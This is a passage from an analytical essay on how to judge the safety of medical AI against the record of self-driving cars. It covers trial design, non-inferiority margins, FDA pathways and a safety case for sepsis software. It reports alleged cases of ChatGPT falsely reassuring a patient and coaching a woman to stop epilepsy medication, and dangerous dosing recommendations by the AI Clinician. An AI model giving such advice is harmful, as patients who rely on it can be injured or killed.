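Delays in reporting missed tumors can make new software look more accurate than radiologists when it is less accurate. Undercounting alone wouldn't bias the comparison, because most of the radiologists' misses also go unreported. But suppose the software missed 100 tumors in its first year, of which 8 have been reported, and radiologists missed 75 in the same number of X-rays five years ago, of which 12 have been reported. The software appears to have missed a third fewer tumors than the radiologists, when it actually missed a third more. The same bias favors any product whose use is growing quickly, because much of its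 record is recent. If use doubles every year, more than half the X-rays the product has read are less than a year old.

A fair comparison would use X-rays of the same age, which means waiting. The alternative is to have independent radiologists reread a random sample, but the sample has to be large. If the software misses one tumor per 1,000 X-rays, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten misses, which is only enough to place the true rate between 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000.

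The advice to release a system early and judge it by its record is weaker when harm is hidden, because the maker may have replaced the software several times before the record means anything. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* notes that researchers have often discovered harms from medical AI, particularly worse performance for some populations, only after deployment. Hidden harm also strengthens the case for honest reporting. Regulators found out about Cruise's omission within days because there was a video and another agency knew about it, but they might find no such evidence if a software company kept quiet about a missed tumor.

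Plenty of medical harm appears quickly, which supports the analogy with driving. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar within hours, and an allergic reaction to the wrong antibiotic can come even sooner. For software that makes decisions of this kind, a running count of harms could work almost as well as it does for cars. Other radiologists can also read the same X-ray and repeat the decision, which nobody can do with a crash. The lesson from driving therefore holds for some medical products and fails for others, depending on how quickly their errors appear.

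### What to divide by

Miles differ from one another, but researchers can match them by place and type of road. Prescriptions vary far more. Renewing a blood pressure drug that a patient has taken for ten years is much safer than starting someone on a blood thinner. In this invented example, half of the doctors' prescriptions are renewals, compared with 95% of the software's:

| Injuries per 1,000 prescriptions | Doctors | Software |
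|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 1 | 2 |
| New prescriptions | 10 | 15 |
| All prescriptions | 5.5 | 2.65 |

The software has a higher injury rate than the doctors at both tasks, yet its overall rate is less than half theirs. If the doctors had handled the software's mix of cases, their rate would have been 1.45, so the software causes about 80% more injuries than they would with the same mix.

Waymo's researchers weighted neighborhoods by where the company's cars drove. The same correction works in medicine only if the records show what made each case risky. A map shows which neighborhood a car was in, but a doctor may have chosen not to use the software for a patient who looked unwell and never recorded the reason.

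A company can also lower its injury rate per consultation without making anyone safer. If consultations are free and take two minutes, healthy people will ask about trivial complaints, and the rate will drop. Counting injuries per patient per year avoids this problem. Sullivan (2026) goes further in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, arguing that evaluators should judge the complete care pathway, including follow-up and system failures. For example, a correct reading of a retinal photograph doesn't help a patient who is never told the result.

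So a threshold such as "four times as safe as a human" means little in medicine until someone has specified the cases. This is another reason to give each system a narrow operational design domain with similar cases. I don't think this difference is fundamental, though. The benchmark injury-crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and researchers found a way to account for that. For decades, medical statisticians have adjusted results for how sick the patients were.

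### Agreeing on the destination

A robotaxi passenger names a destination, and afterwards nobody disputes whether the car got there. Patients with the same illness, however, may want different things from treatment.

Suppose an operation gives a patient an 80% chance of surviving for five years but leaves lasting pain, while drugs give a 70% chance without the pain. Let v be the value the patient puts on life with the pain, where life without it counts as 1. The operation is the better choice if

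0.8 × v > 0.7

which means that v must be above 0.875. A patient who puts v at 0.95 should have the operation, and one who puts it at 0.8 should take the drugs, even if their scans are identical. Software that sent both of them to surgery would have the best possible survival record, and it would have given the second patient the wrong treatment. No accident rate would reveal this.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to let software make whole treatment decisions because it gets better outcomes on average. It is much less of a problem for narrow tasks, such as judging whether a photograph shows diabetic retinopathy, where the answer doesn't depend on what the patient values.

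Driving involves trade-offs too. Someone at the company has to decide how much room the car leaves a cyclist and how much time it will lose by waiting, and the passenger has no say in either. The passenger picks the destination and the software handles the rest, which isn't a bad model for medicine. Software could estimate the 80% and the 70%, and the patient could supply v, perhaps after talking it over with a doctor. (Nothing guarantees that a doctor working alone would ask about v either.)

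### Who agreed to the risk

Pedestrians cannot choose whether to share the road with driverless cars, which is the main reason for a strict legal minimum standard of safety. Because patients can refuse medical software, there is a case for letting informed patients accept software that regulators would consider too risky to impose on everyone.

Patients can refuse the use of AI in their care only if they know about it. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of American adults think it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they are using AI. The law may not require this. Ueda and colleagues write that Japan has no clearly established duty to explain AI's role in a diagnosis, though they expect that to change if AI takes on a more central role.

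Consent is hardest to assess when the alternative is no care. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous month, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they couldn't.

Consent can be meaningful even when the alternative is bad. People with incurable cancer join trials of unproven drugs because they have few other options, and most of us think they are entitled to. But those patients learn what researchers know about the risks, and an ethics board has already decided that the trial is reasonable to offer. Consent to medical software means little if patients don't know how often it is wrong, or if the clinic asking for their consent has let its eye specialist go.

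I think consent is a reason to permit software that is worse than a specialist, but not software that might be worse than nothing. Drug regulation already limits consent in a similar way, since a company can't sell an unapproved drug just because the buyer accepts the risk.

Like self-driving cars, which can hit pedestrians, medical AI can harm people who never agreed to its risks. If software misses a case of tuberculosis, the patient may infect their family. Unnecessary antibiotics breed resistant bacteria that infect other people, and false alarms lengthen the wait for everyone who needs the same specialist. Young children and unconscious patients can't consent to the use of AI in their own care. The stricter standard used for self-driving cars still applies to all these people.

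### Experiments are easier on patients

Nobody has run a randomized trial of driverless cars, and one would be hard to run. A company could randomly assign ride requests to robotaxis and human drivers. But at the benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, human drivers have about one serious crash per 4.7 million miles, so the trial would need about 47 million miles of human driving to expect even ten. The robotaxis would also affect the traffic around them, including the human drivers in the other group.

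Patients are easier to randomize because one person's treatment usually has little effect on the next person's. Many medical outcomes are also common enough to study quickly. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

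In the earlier example of diabetic eye disease, software found 87% of cases and primary care doctors found 50%. Putting those rates into the formula gives about 21 people with the disease in each group. If one person in ten has the disease, the trial needs roughly 420 participants in total, and a specialist must examine all of them to establish who has it.

Measuring changes in rare injuries requires very large trials. To detect a fall from 10 injuries per 1,000 patients to 8, a trial would need about 35,000 people in each group. The Incidental Economist argued that trials would be even less help than observational data, partly because doctors perform better than usual when they know they are in a trial. Sample size is a real obstacle for rare harms, but the change in doctors' performance is less of a worry because it makes the software look worse than it is, which makes the trial harder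 to pass.

Medicine can demand more proof before release than road regulators could, at least of benefits, but it hasn't always done so. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* cites systematic reviews that found many evaluations of medical AI had a high risk of bias and lacked clinically relevant outcomes.

American regulators are considering a move in the other direction for medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate them. One idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November.

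This approach is close to how states have treated driverless cars. It seems reasonable for software that adjusts insulin, whose mistakes soon show up in the patient's blood sugar, but a bad idea for software that reads X-rays if monitoring would pick up only 8 of the first 100 missed tumors within a year.

### Chatbots that nobody licensed

California could order Waymo's cars off the freeways because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate. No regulator has similar power over general chatbots, which already give medical advice. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

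*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

Most people probably use AI advice alongside ordinary care, but Gallup found that 14% of recent users, or about 14 million adults by its projection, had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them. The health research organization KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health.

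Some of these people have few other sources of medical help. Willison (2026) quotes Chengpeng Mou, an OpenAI executive, as saying that Americans who live at least half an hour's drive from a hospital send ChatGPT about 600,000 health care messages a week. Mou also said that seven in ten messages arrive outside clinic hours.

MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT supports professional care and doesn't replace it. The company had physicians write test cases and try out its Health feature before release. This is somewhat like carmakers certifying their own vehicles, except that carmakers have federal standards to certify against.

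Nobody knows how often ChatGPT's health advice hurts people. If it seriously harmed one user in a million each week, that would be 300 people, and most would probably never connect the harm to the chatbot. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT described his dizziness and blood pressure swings as "not something dangerous". He put off treatment for about six weeks and nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who, they allege, stopped taking her epilepsy medication after ChatGPT coached her to. Even if every allegation is true, two cases can't give a rate, and they leave out anyone whose life ChatGPT saved by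 telling them to go to the emergency room.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for an error rate. Only 5% of the chatbot health users in the June survey found the information unhelpful, but people who are falsely reassured also find it helpful until their illness gets worse.

This weakens any plan to release medical AI gradually, because much of it is already available. If regulators make it very hard to sell software to clinics, some patients will turn to a free chatbot that no regulator has reviewed, not to a doctor. Regulators should therefore probably compare clinical software with ChatGPT rather than with no care.

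Winters has asked the court to halt the Health feature until independent auditors verify that it is safe. If the court agreed, its order would function partly like a permit requirement, but one imposed after the product had reached the public.

Driver assistance is still a useful comparison here. Carmakers also sell it without prior approval and tell the driver to stay in charge. Drivers stopped watching the road even though they knew how to drive. This suggests that OpenAI's advice to verify important information won't do much, especially since most patients couldn't spot a wrong diagnosis if they tried.

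### Aviation as a rival model

Some writers think medicine should learn from airlines rather than self-driving cars. Pilots have worked with automation for decades, and flying has become extremely safe. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of eye doctors and aviation experts, proposes treating AI as a "digital copilot", with the clinician still in command.

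Their main lesson is that people who rely on automation lose skills in a predictable way and can get them back with practice. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand in good weather when the workload is low. Ong and colleagues suggest that doctors should likewise handle a minimum number of cases without AI, which would also show whether their unaided performance was slipping. Hospitals rarely measure this, though Britain's diabetic eye screening program regularly tests the people who grade its images.

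Pilots also rehearse failures. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Ong and colleagues want similar sessions in which the AI gives wrong answers and doctors have to notice, as well as unannounced breaks from AI during ordinary work. They would also apply to doctors the rule that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step until they do.

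*Stratospheric safety standards*, by Ouyang, describes how a team led by MIT researchers wants to improve the reporting of medical errors. Doctors and nurses often hide errors because they fear punishment, so the team proposes copying the "limited immunity" that lets American pilots keep their licenses after an unintentional unsafe act. The team also wants an independent body, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, to audit health AI that malfunctions. The board leaves enforcement to another agency, a system that Congress took decades to build.

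The psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus thinks the comparison with autopilot fails. A plane can land itself in fog because the runway is fixed, the physics is predictable, and engineers have tested the system exhaustively for that one job. Pilots still use the system for fewer than 1% of landings. Lazarus (2026) argues in *AI in medicine vs. aviation* that in hard medical problems "the destination itself may be contested", and that the doctor should never step aside entirely.

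I think the first half of that is right and the second half goes too far. Reading a retinal photograph for one disease is about as close as medicine gets to the fixed conditions of a runway, and clinics already let software do it alone. Lazarus also objects only to autopilot as a model, not to learning from aviation. He wants doctors to learn from pilots who know when to distrust their instruments. Ong and colleagues want roughly the same thing and share his worry about limits. Pilots may not use automatic landing systems above a maximum crosswind, and nobody has yet shown how to give a chatbot boundaries that clear.

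Aviation has the same advantages over medicine as driving, because crashes are obvious and everyone on board agrees on the destination. Incident reporting still transfers fairly well to medicine because a nurse can report a near miss before anyone gets hurt, though somebody has to notice it first. The training proposals assume a trained professional at the controls, so aviation is the better guide to AI that assists doctors. It is much less useful where software works alone, as in the retinal test.

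## Proof before deployment: trials and regulatory clearance

A developer can test an automated system in simulations or on old records without putting anyone at risk. But someone eventually has to use it on real roads or real patients to find out how it affects people. Much of the argument about proof before deployment concerns how much developers can learn from the safe tests before the risky ones begin.

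### What each kind of test can show

Carmakers and makers of clinical AI have developed roughly parallel series of tests:

| Driving | Clinical AI | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Stored patient records | How the system handles thousands of situations, including rare ones | What would have happened if the system had been in charge |
| Closed track | Simulated cases, written or acted | Whether it copes with a hazard that testers choose | Whether it copes with a hazard nobody thought of |
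| Road tests with a safety driver | Silent running, in which clinicians don't see the output | How it performs on the ordinary mix of cases | How safe it is with nobody else in charge |
| Driverless operation | Prospective study, which follows patients as clinics use the software | How often harm occurs | Whether something other than the system explains the result |
| None so far | Randomized trial | Whether the system caused the difference | Rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |

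Testing on recorded data has the same weakness in both fields. If engineers replay a recorded drive and the new software brakes earlier than the real driver did, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording, so the replay may show a collision that a real driver would have avoided. Medical records have this problem whenever the software recommends a different treatment, because they show what happened to a patient on one drug but not what would have happened on another. Tests of diagnostic software are less affected, because the software's reading of an X-ray doesn't change the X-ray.

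The third row is the loosest match. A car with a safety driver operates in real traffic, and other drivers react to it. Software that runs silently beside a doctor affects nobody, which makes the test safer and less informative. The hospital learns how often the software and the doctor disagree, but it still has to find out which was right.

Good results on stored records often disappear in practice. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Human call handlers miss more than a quarter of these cases, and the software was very accurate on recordings, but giving it to call handlers has not demonstrably improved their performance. The paper describes a similar problem with software that identifies hospital patients who are getting worse. Simpler alerts already catch many of these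 patients, but staff don't always step up treatment in response. A more accurate alert won't help if the delay occurs after the alert.

### Non-inferiority trials

Makers of clinical AI often don't need to prove that their software is better than a doctor. If it is cheaper or faster, or reaches people who can't get an appointment, showing that it isn't much worse may be enough. Researchers test this with a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial starts, they choose a margin, which is how much worse they will allow the results to be. Afterwards, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in results between the two groups, and the software passes only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin.

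Suppose a trial includes 1,000 people who have a disease. Specialists examine 500 of them and miss 50, or 10%. Software examines the other 500 and misses 55, or 11%. The interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and n is the number of people in each group. This gives 1 ± 3.8 percentage points. The software might therefore miss 2.8 fewer cases per 100 than the specialists, or 4.8 more. With a margin of 5 points it passes, and with a margin of 4 it fails.

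No statistical method can determine which margin is right, and the patients it affects seldom have a say in choosing it. If 10,000 people with the disease go through the program each year, a margin of 5 points means accepting software that could miss nearly 500 more of them than specialists would. That may be reasonable if the software halves a six-month wait. It is much harder to justify if the only benefit is a lower wage bill, because the savings don't go to the patients whose disease is missed.

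It also matters who sets the margin, because a wider margin requires fewer patients, and a company paying for its own trial will be tempted to choose one. If both miss rates are really 10%, a trial needs about 560 sick patients per group to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 14,000 with a margin of 1 point.

Finding "no significant difference" does not show non-inferiority, though press releases often treat it as if it does. Small trials often fail to detect real differences. If specialists missed 5 of 50 cases and software missed 6 of 50, the difference would be far from significant, but the software could still be missing 14 more cases per 100 than the specialists.

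### MASAI: AI in breast screening

The largest randomized test of AI in cancer screening is MASAI, a non-inferiority trial at four sites in southwestern Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either the standard way or with AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists in this group could also see what the software had marked as suspicious.

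The main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some of these are tumors that the radiologists missed, which is exactly the kind of harm that takes years to appear. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
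| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial's non-inferiority margin was a 20% increase, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly, and it would have failed with a 15% margin. At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. I still consider this a strong result, because the best estimate is a lower rate with AI and radiologists did 44% less reading.

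The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Counting both kinds, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal, so most of the 65 additional cancers would probably have been found later or never. Finding a dangerous tumor early can save a life, but treating one that would never have caused symptoms only does harm. The next rounds of screening should help to separate the two, because if the extra tumors were found early, fewer should turn up in the AI group later. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

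MASAI also tested only one AI product, with experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial supports replacing the second reader with AI for most women but not removing both readers.

### Penda Health: better decisions, same patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most of the patients. In 2025 it tested AI Consult, a tool built with OpenAI's technology that checks the clinician's notes at several points in a visit. Green means no concerns, yellow means advice, and red means a warning that the clinician must look at before continuing. Korom and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

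The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. Support from Penda contributed to these results. Clinicians often left red warnings unresolved at first, but did so less after Penda began coaching them and tracking how they used the tool.

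The effect on patients was much less clear. When Penda followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a real difference of that size, so the study was too small to show whether the tool helped patients.

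The figures imply that raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, although nearly all of those patients got better. Many of the errors must have been harmless, or the illnesses minor. The raters were also judging written records, and a tool that comments on notes will tend to produce fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in documentation rather than care.

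The randomized trial in Kenyan clinics that Ranji cites supports the same conclusion, since documentation improved but treatment failed just as often. OpenAI helped to run the earlier study and sells the underlying model, but bias seems unlikely to be the main problem, since the paper reported the weak patient results. The choice of measure matters because a regulator who had accepted ratings of the notes as proof would have approved the tool for a benefit that patients might not receive.

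### Trials of software that acts alone

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, had to pass a trial without a clinician to correct it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abramoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography photographed the patients' eyes after brief training. Experts at a reading center in Wisconsin separately examined more detailed images of the same eyes, and their judgment served as the correct answer. The developers could not change the software during the trial.

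Of the 819 people in the main analysis, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software found 87.2% of those cases, above the 85% goal the researchers had set beforehand. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be a little below that goal. The software also correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against a goal of 82.5%, and gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose eyes the experts could grade.

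The trial's design is a good model for autonomous AI because it tested the software, the camera and an inexperienced operator together in the kind of clinic that would use them. Its main limit is that it measured accuracy but not what happened to patients afterward. A patient with a correct positive result still has to see a specialist and get treatment for the test to save any sight. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors, and Abramoff, who led it, had founded the company.

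The evidence influenced both insurance coverage and medical practice. Saenz and colleagues write that Medicare began paying for this kind of test nationally and that professional standards of care came to include it.

A later randomized trial covered part of the missing pathway. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during a regular diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. That is a large gain in completed exams from software that is less accurate than a specialist. Of the 25 people the AI flagged, 16 went on to see a specialist and nine did not.

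There is little randomized evidence for more ambitious systems. The insulin trial that Emanuel and his co-authors rely on had only 32 participants. In March 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a notable randomized, double-blind trial of AI therapy agents made by the company Limbic. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, calls it the best public look at the evidence behind any device in TEMPO, an FDA pilot program for digital health products that has accepted Limbic. The public record doesn't show what evidence the FDA reviewed. Blinding is valuable in a trial like this because people's reports of their own mood depend partly on what they think is treating them. But a trial of therapy conversations provides little evidence about software that prescribes drugs or rules out a heart attack, just as Waymo's miles provide little evidence about Tesla.

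### How medical AI reaches the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most of those it reviews reach the market by one of three routes.

Most AI devices use the first route, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The maker can often do this with laboratory tests and stored images instead of a trial. The second, De Novo classification, is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. IDx-DR took this route in April 2018, and makers of later eye tests could then claim equivalence to it. The third, premarket approval, is for the highest-risk devices and usually requires clinical trials showing that the device itself is safe and effective.

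Comparison with an earlier product has the same weakness as a chain of non-inferiority trials. If the first product may be 5 points worse than doctors, and each of the next two may be 5 points worse than the one before, the third could be 15 points worse than doctors. The FDA can prevent this by attaching conditions to a De Novo decision. It did so for the eye test, requiring makers of similar products to supply their own clinical performance data.

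Prospective evidence is uncommon. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public summaries for 903 devices. Of these, 505 reported a study of clinical performance. The summaries described 193 of those studies as retrospective, 41 as prospective and 12 as randomized. Another 218 summaries stated that the maker had done no such study. Public summaries may leave out work that the FDA saw, so the true figures could be somewhat better, but hospitals have to choose products based on what is public.

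A low share of trials isn't necessarily a problem. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber on a scan probably doesn't need a randomized trial, just as a new tape measure doesn't. Trials matter more for software that changes what doctors do, because its results on stored records have often failed to carry over to clinical use. Habli and colleagues point out that a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union, also doesn't guarantee that a particular hospital will use the device safely.

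Some software never goes through FDA review because it only advises clinicians and is therefore exempt. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images. In January 2026 the agency loosened its reading of the exemption, so that a product may in some circumstances offer a clinician one recommendation instead of a list of options. The change will let many simple tools avoid a pointless review. It also makes safety depend more on the clinician's ability to spot bad advice, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to rely on that ability.

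### Generative AI

*FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that the FDA built its system for products that stay the same after approval. Generative AI fits that system badly because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, patients can ask it anything, and the company that supplies the underlying model may change that model without the device maker's involvement. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorized nearly 1,000 AI devices, none of them generative, when its advisers first met to discuss generative AI in November 2024.

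Since then at least one product has come close. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a language model conducts UpDoc's conversations on top of a fixed protocol, and a clinician supervises. Whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device depends partly on the definition, but this design is a sensible way to limit what the unpredictable language model can do.

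Ordinary medical device law applies to generative AI, which still has no separate rule. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do everything it discusses. A law firm alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI in general in 2019, and the main guidance took years to follow.

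The paper would judge a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In the FDA examples that Innolitics lists, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, but advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency room is high-risk, even though it is only advice. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician is rated less risky than starting treatment for a stroke without one.

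The FDA's approach is better than simply dividing AI into assistive and autonomous, because it accounts for patients who get bad advice at home and have nobody to correct it. The FDA also doesn't accept that adding "talk to your doctor" softens a firm instruction. It would count too much caution as an error, because a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency room would be useless even though it would never miss a heart attack.

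For the evidence itself, the agency borrows from the way doctors qualify. A product would first take a kind of exam, made up of tests of medical knowledge, of safety behavior (such as recognizing an emergency) and of consistency when someone rephrases the question. The maker would then confirm the results by one or more of five methods:

- running the product on past patients' data
- running it silently during real care
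- testing it with actors
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes randomized

The FDA reasons that software need not be tested on every situation it might meet, because doctors aren't either. The comparison is flawed because examiners can keep exams for people short by taking basic abilities for granted. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a candidate would drive over a fire hose, but Cruise's self-driving cars drove through active fire scenes. Software can know more medicine than its examiners and still fail at something no human candidate would get wrong, so its exam has to include questions too basic to ask a doctor. The FDA also recognizes the danger that developers may have trained the model on public test questions.

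The agency would even let a language model grade the answers, if the grader were independent of the company and of the model's developer. That would make much larger tests affordable. But two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, in which case the grader will mark wrong answers correct, so human experts would still have to grade a sample.

Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how those levels correspond to the existing three classes. Innolitics strongly favors the FDA's idea of accepting weaker evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, partly because the cost of premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics helps companies through FDA review, and its clients would benefit from cheaper routes to market. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*,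 notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed for this tradeoff between evidence and monitoring, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that hospital and doctor groups want developers to be responsible for these products' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part measure of risk but warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

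The American Medical Association holds two positions that are hard to reconcile. It has called for oversight that depends on risk, which would presumably let some low-risk products act alone. But at its annual meeting in June 2026, its delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". Read literally, those policies would rule out the eye test that primary care clinics have used since 2018, along with the FDA's example of strep throat. A doctors' organization has an obvious interest in that outcome. The AMA would be more persuasive if it named the many tasks for which the evidence of autonomous performance is too weak.

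### Safety cases and the AI Clinician

Trials are a poor way to find rare dangers. A system could seriously injure no one in a trial of several hundred patients and still have a serious injury rate that no hospital would accept. Engineers who build nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have long had the same problem, and one of their answers is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its writers list the ways the system could hurt someone, state what it must do to prevent each one, and show that it does, so that a critic can challenge any step.

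UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles that Koopman helped to write, is built around the safety case. Developers of health software for England's National Health Service must also produce a safety case.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example of safety assurance for the AI Clinician, experimental software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sepsis is a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. Patients often need fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Too little of either can leave organs short of blood, and too much can damage them. Doctors disagree about the right doses, so the software's recommendations can't be tested against an agreed answer.

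The researchers' way around this was to ask which decisions almost any doctor would call dangerous. With clinical experts and the medical literature they defined four. They then looked for them in the records of intensive care patients, which contained 984,269 points at which someone had to choose a dose:

| Dangerous decision | Times the situation arose | How often clinicians made that decision |
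|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressors despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluids when blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluids for a patient who already has too much | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made fewer of these dangerous decisions than the doctors had in three of the four situations, and in the third row the difference was too small to be sure of. The software had learned by trial and error on the records, earning points when a patient survived for 90 days and losing them when a patient died. To try to make it safer, Festor and colleagues added a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision and trained it again.

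| | Dangerous decisions | Reduction compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | about 6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 12% |

The researchers estimated that the retrained software was still much better than the clinicians at keeping patients alive. That estimate is the weakest part of the argument because it comes from the same records, and no patient has received the treatment the software recommended. The counts in the table also come from the training data. A full safety case would need patients from other hospitals.

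The comparison with clinicians also needs caution. When doctors make a "dangerous" decision more than half the time, either intensive care is very bad or the definition includes some reasonable choices. Festor and colleagues found that doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well, which suggests that some of them had looked at the patient and decided to wait. Doctors can see things at the bedside that the records don't contain.

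The software was trained to avoid dangerous recommendations but still made 18,929 of them, which is a lot. A penalty only discourages a decision, so the obvious next step would be a separate rule that blocks the four decisions, or at least stops the software and calls a doctor, much as UpDoc's fixed protocol limits its language model. The researchers present the work as a demonstration and say the AI Clinician is not ready for use.

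Even this incomplete safety case tests a rare situation more thoroughly than a trial of ordinary size could. The situation in the third row came up about once in 1,500 decisions. A trial that recorded 10,000 decisions would contain about seven examples, too few to learn much from. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so they could pull 661 examples from the records and check them all. If the retrained software had withheld fluids in most of those examples, its average performance would hardly have changed, but a reader of the safety case would have seen the failure.

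A safety case can fail because it omits a hazard. The researchers considered four ways to give the wrong dose. They did not examine, for example, what the software would do if a nurse entered a blood pressure incorrectly or a monitor came loose. A precaution against one hazard can also create another. Cruise programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact because a stopped car in a traffic lane is dangerous. The argument for that rule would have looked sound on paper, but one night a car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

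## Permission in stages and monitoring afterwards

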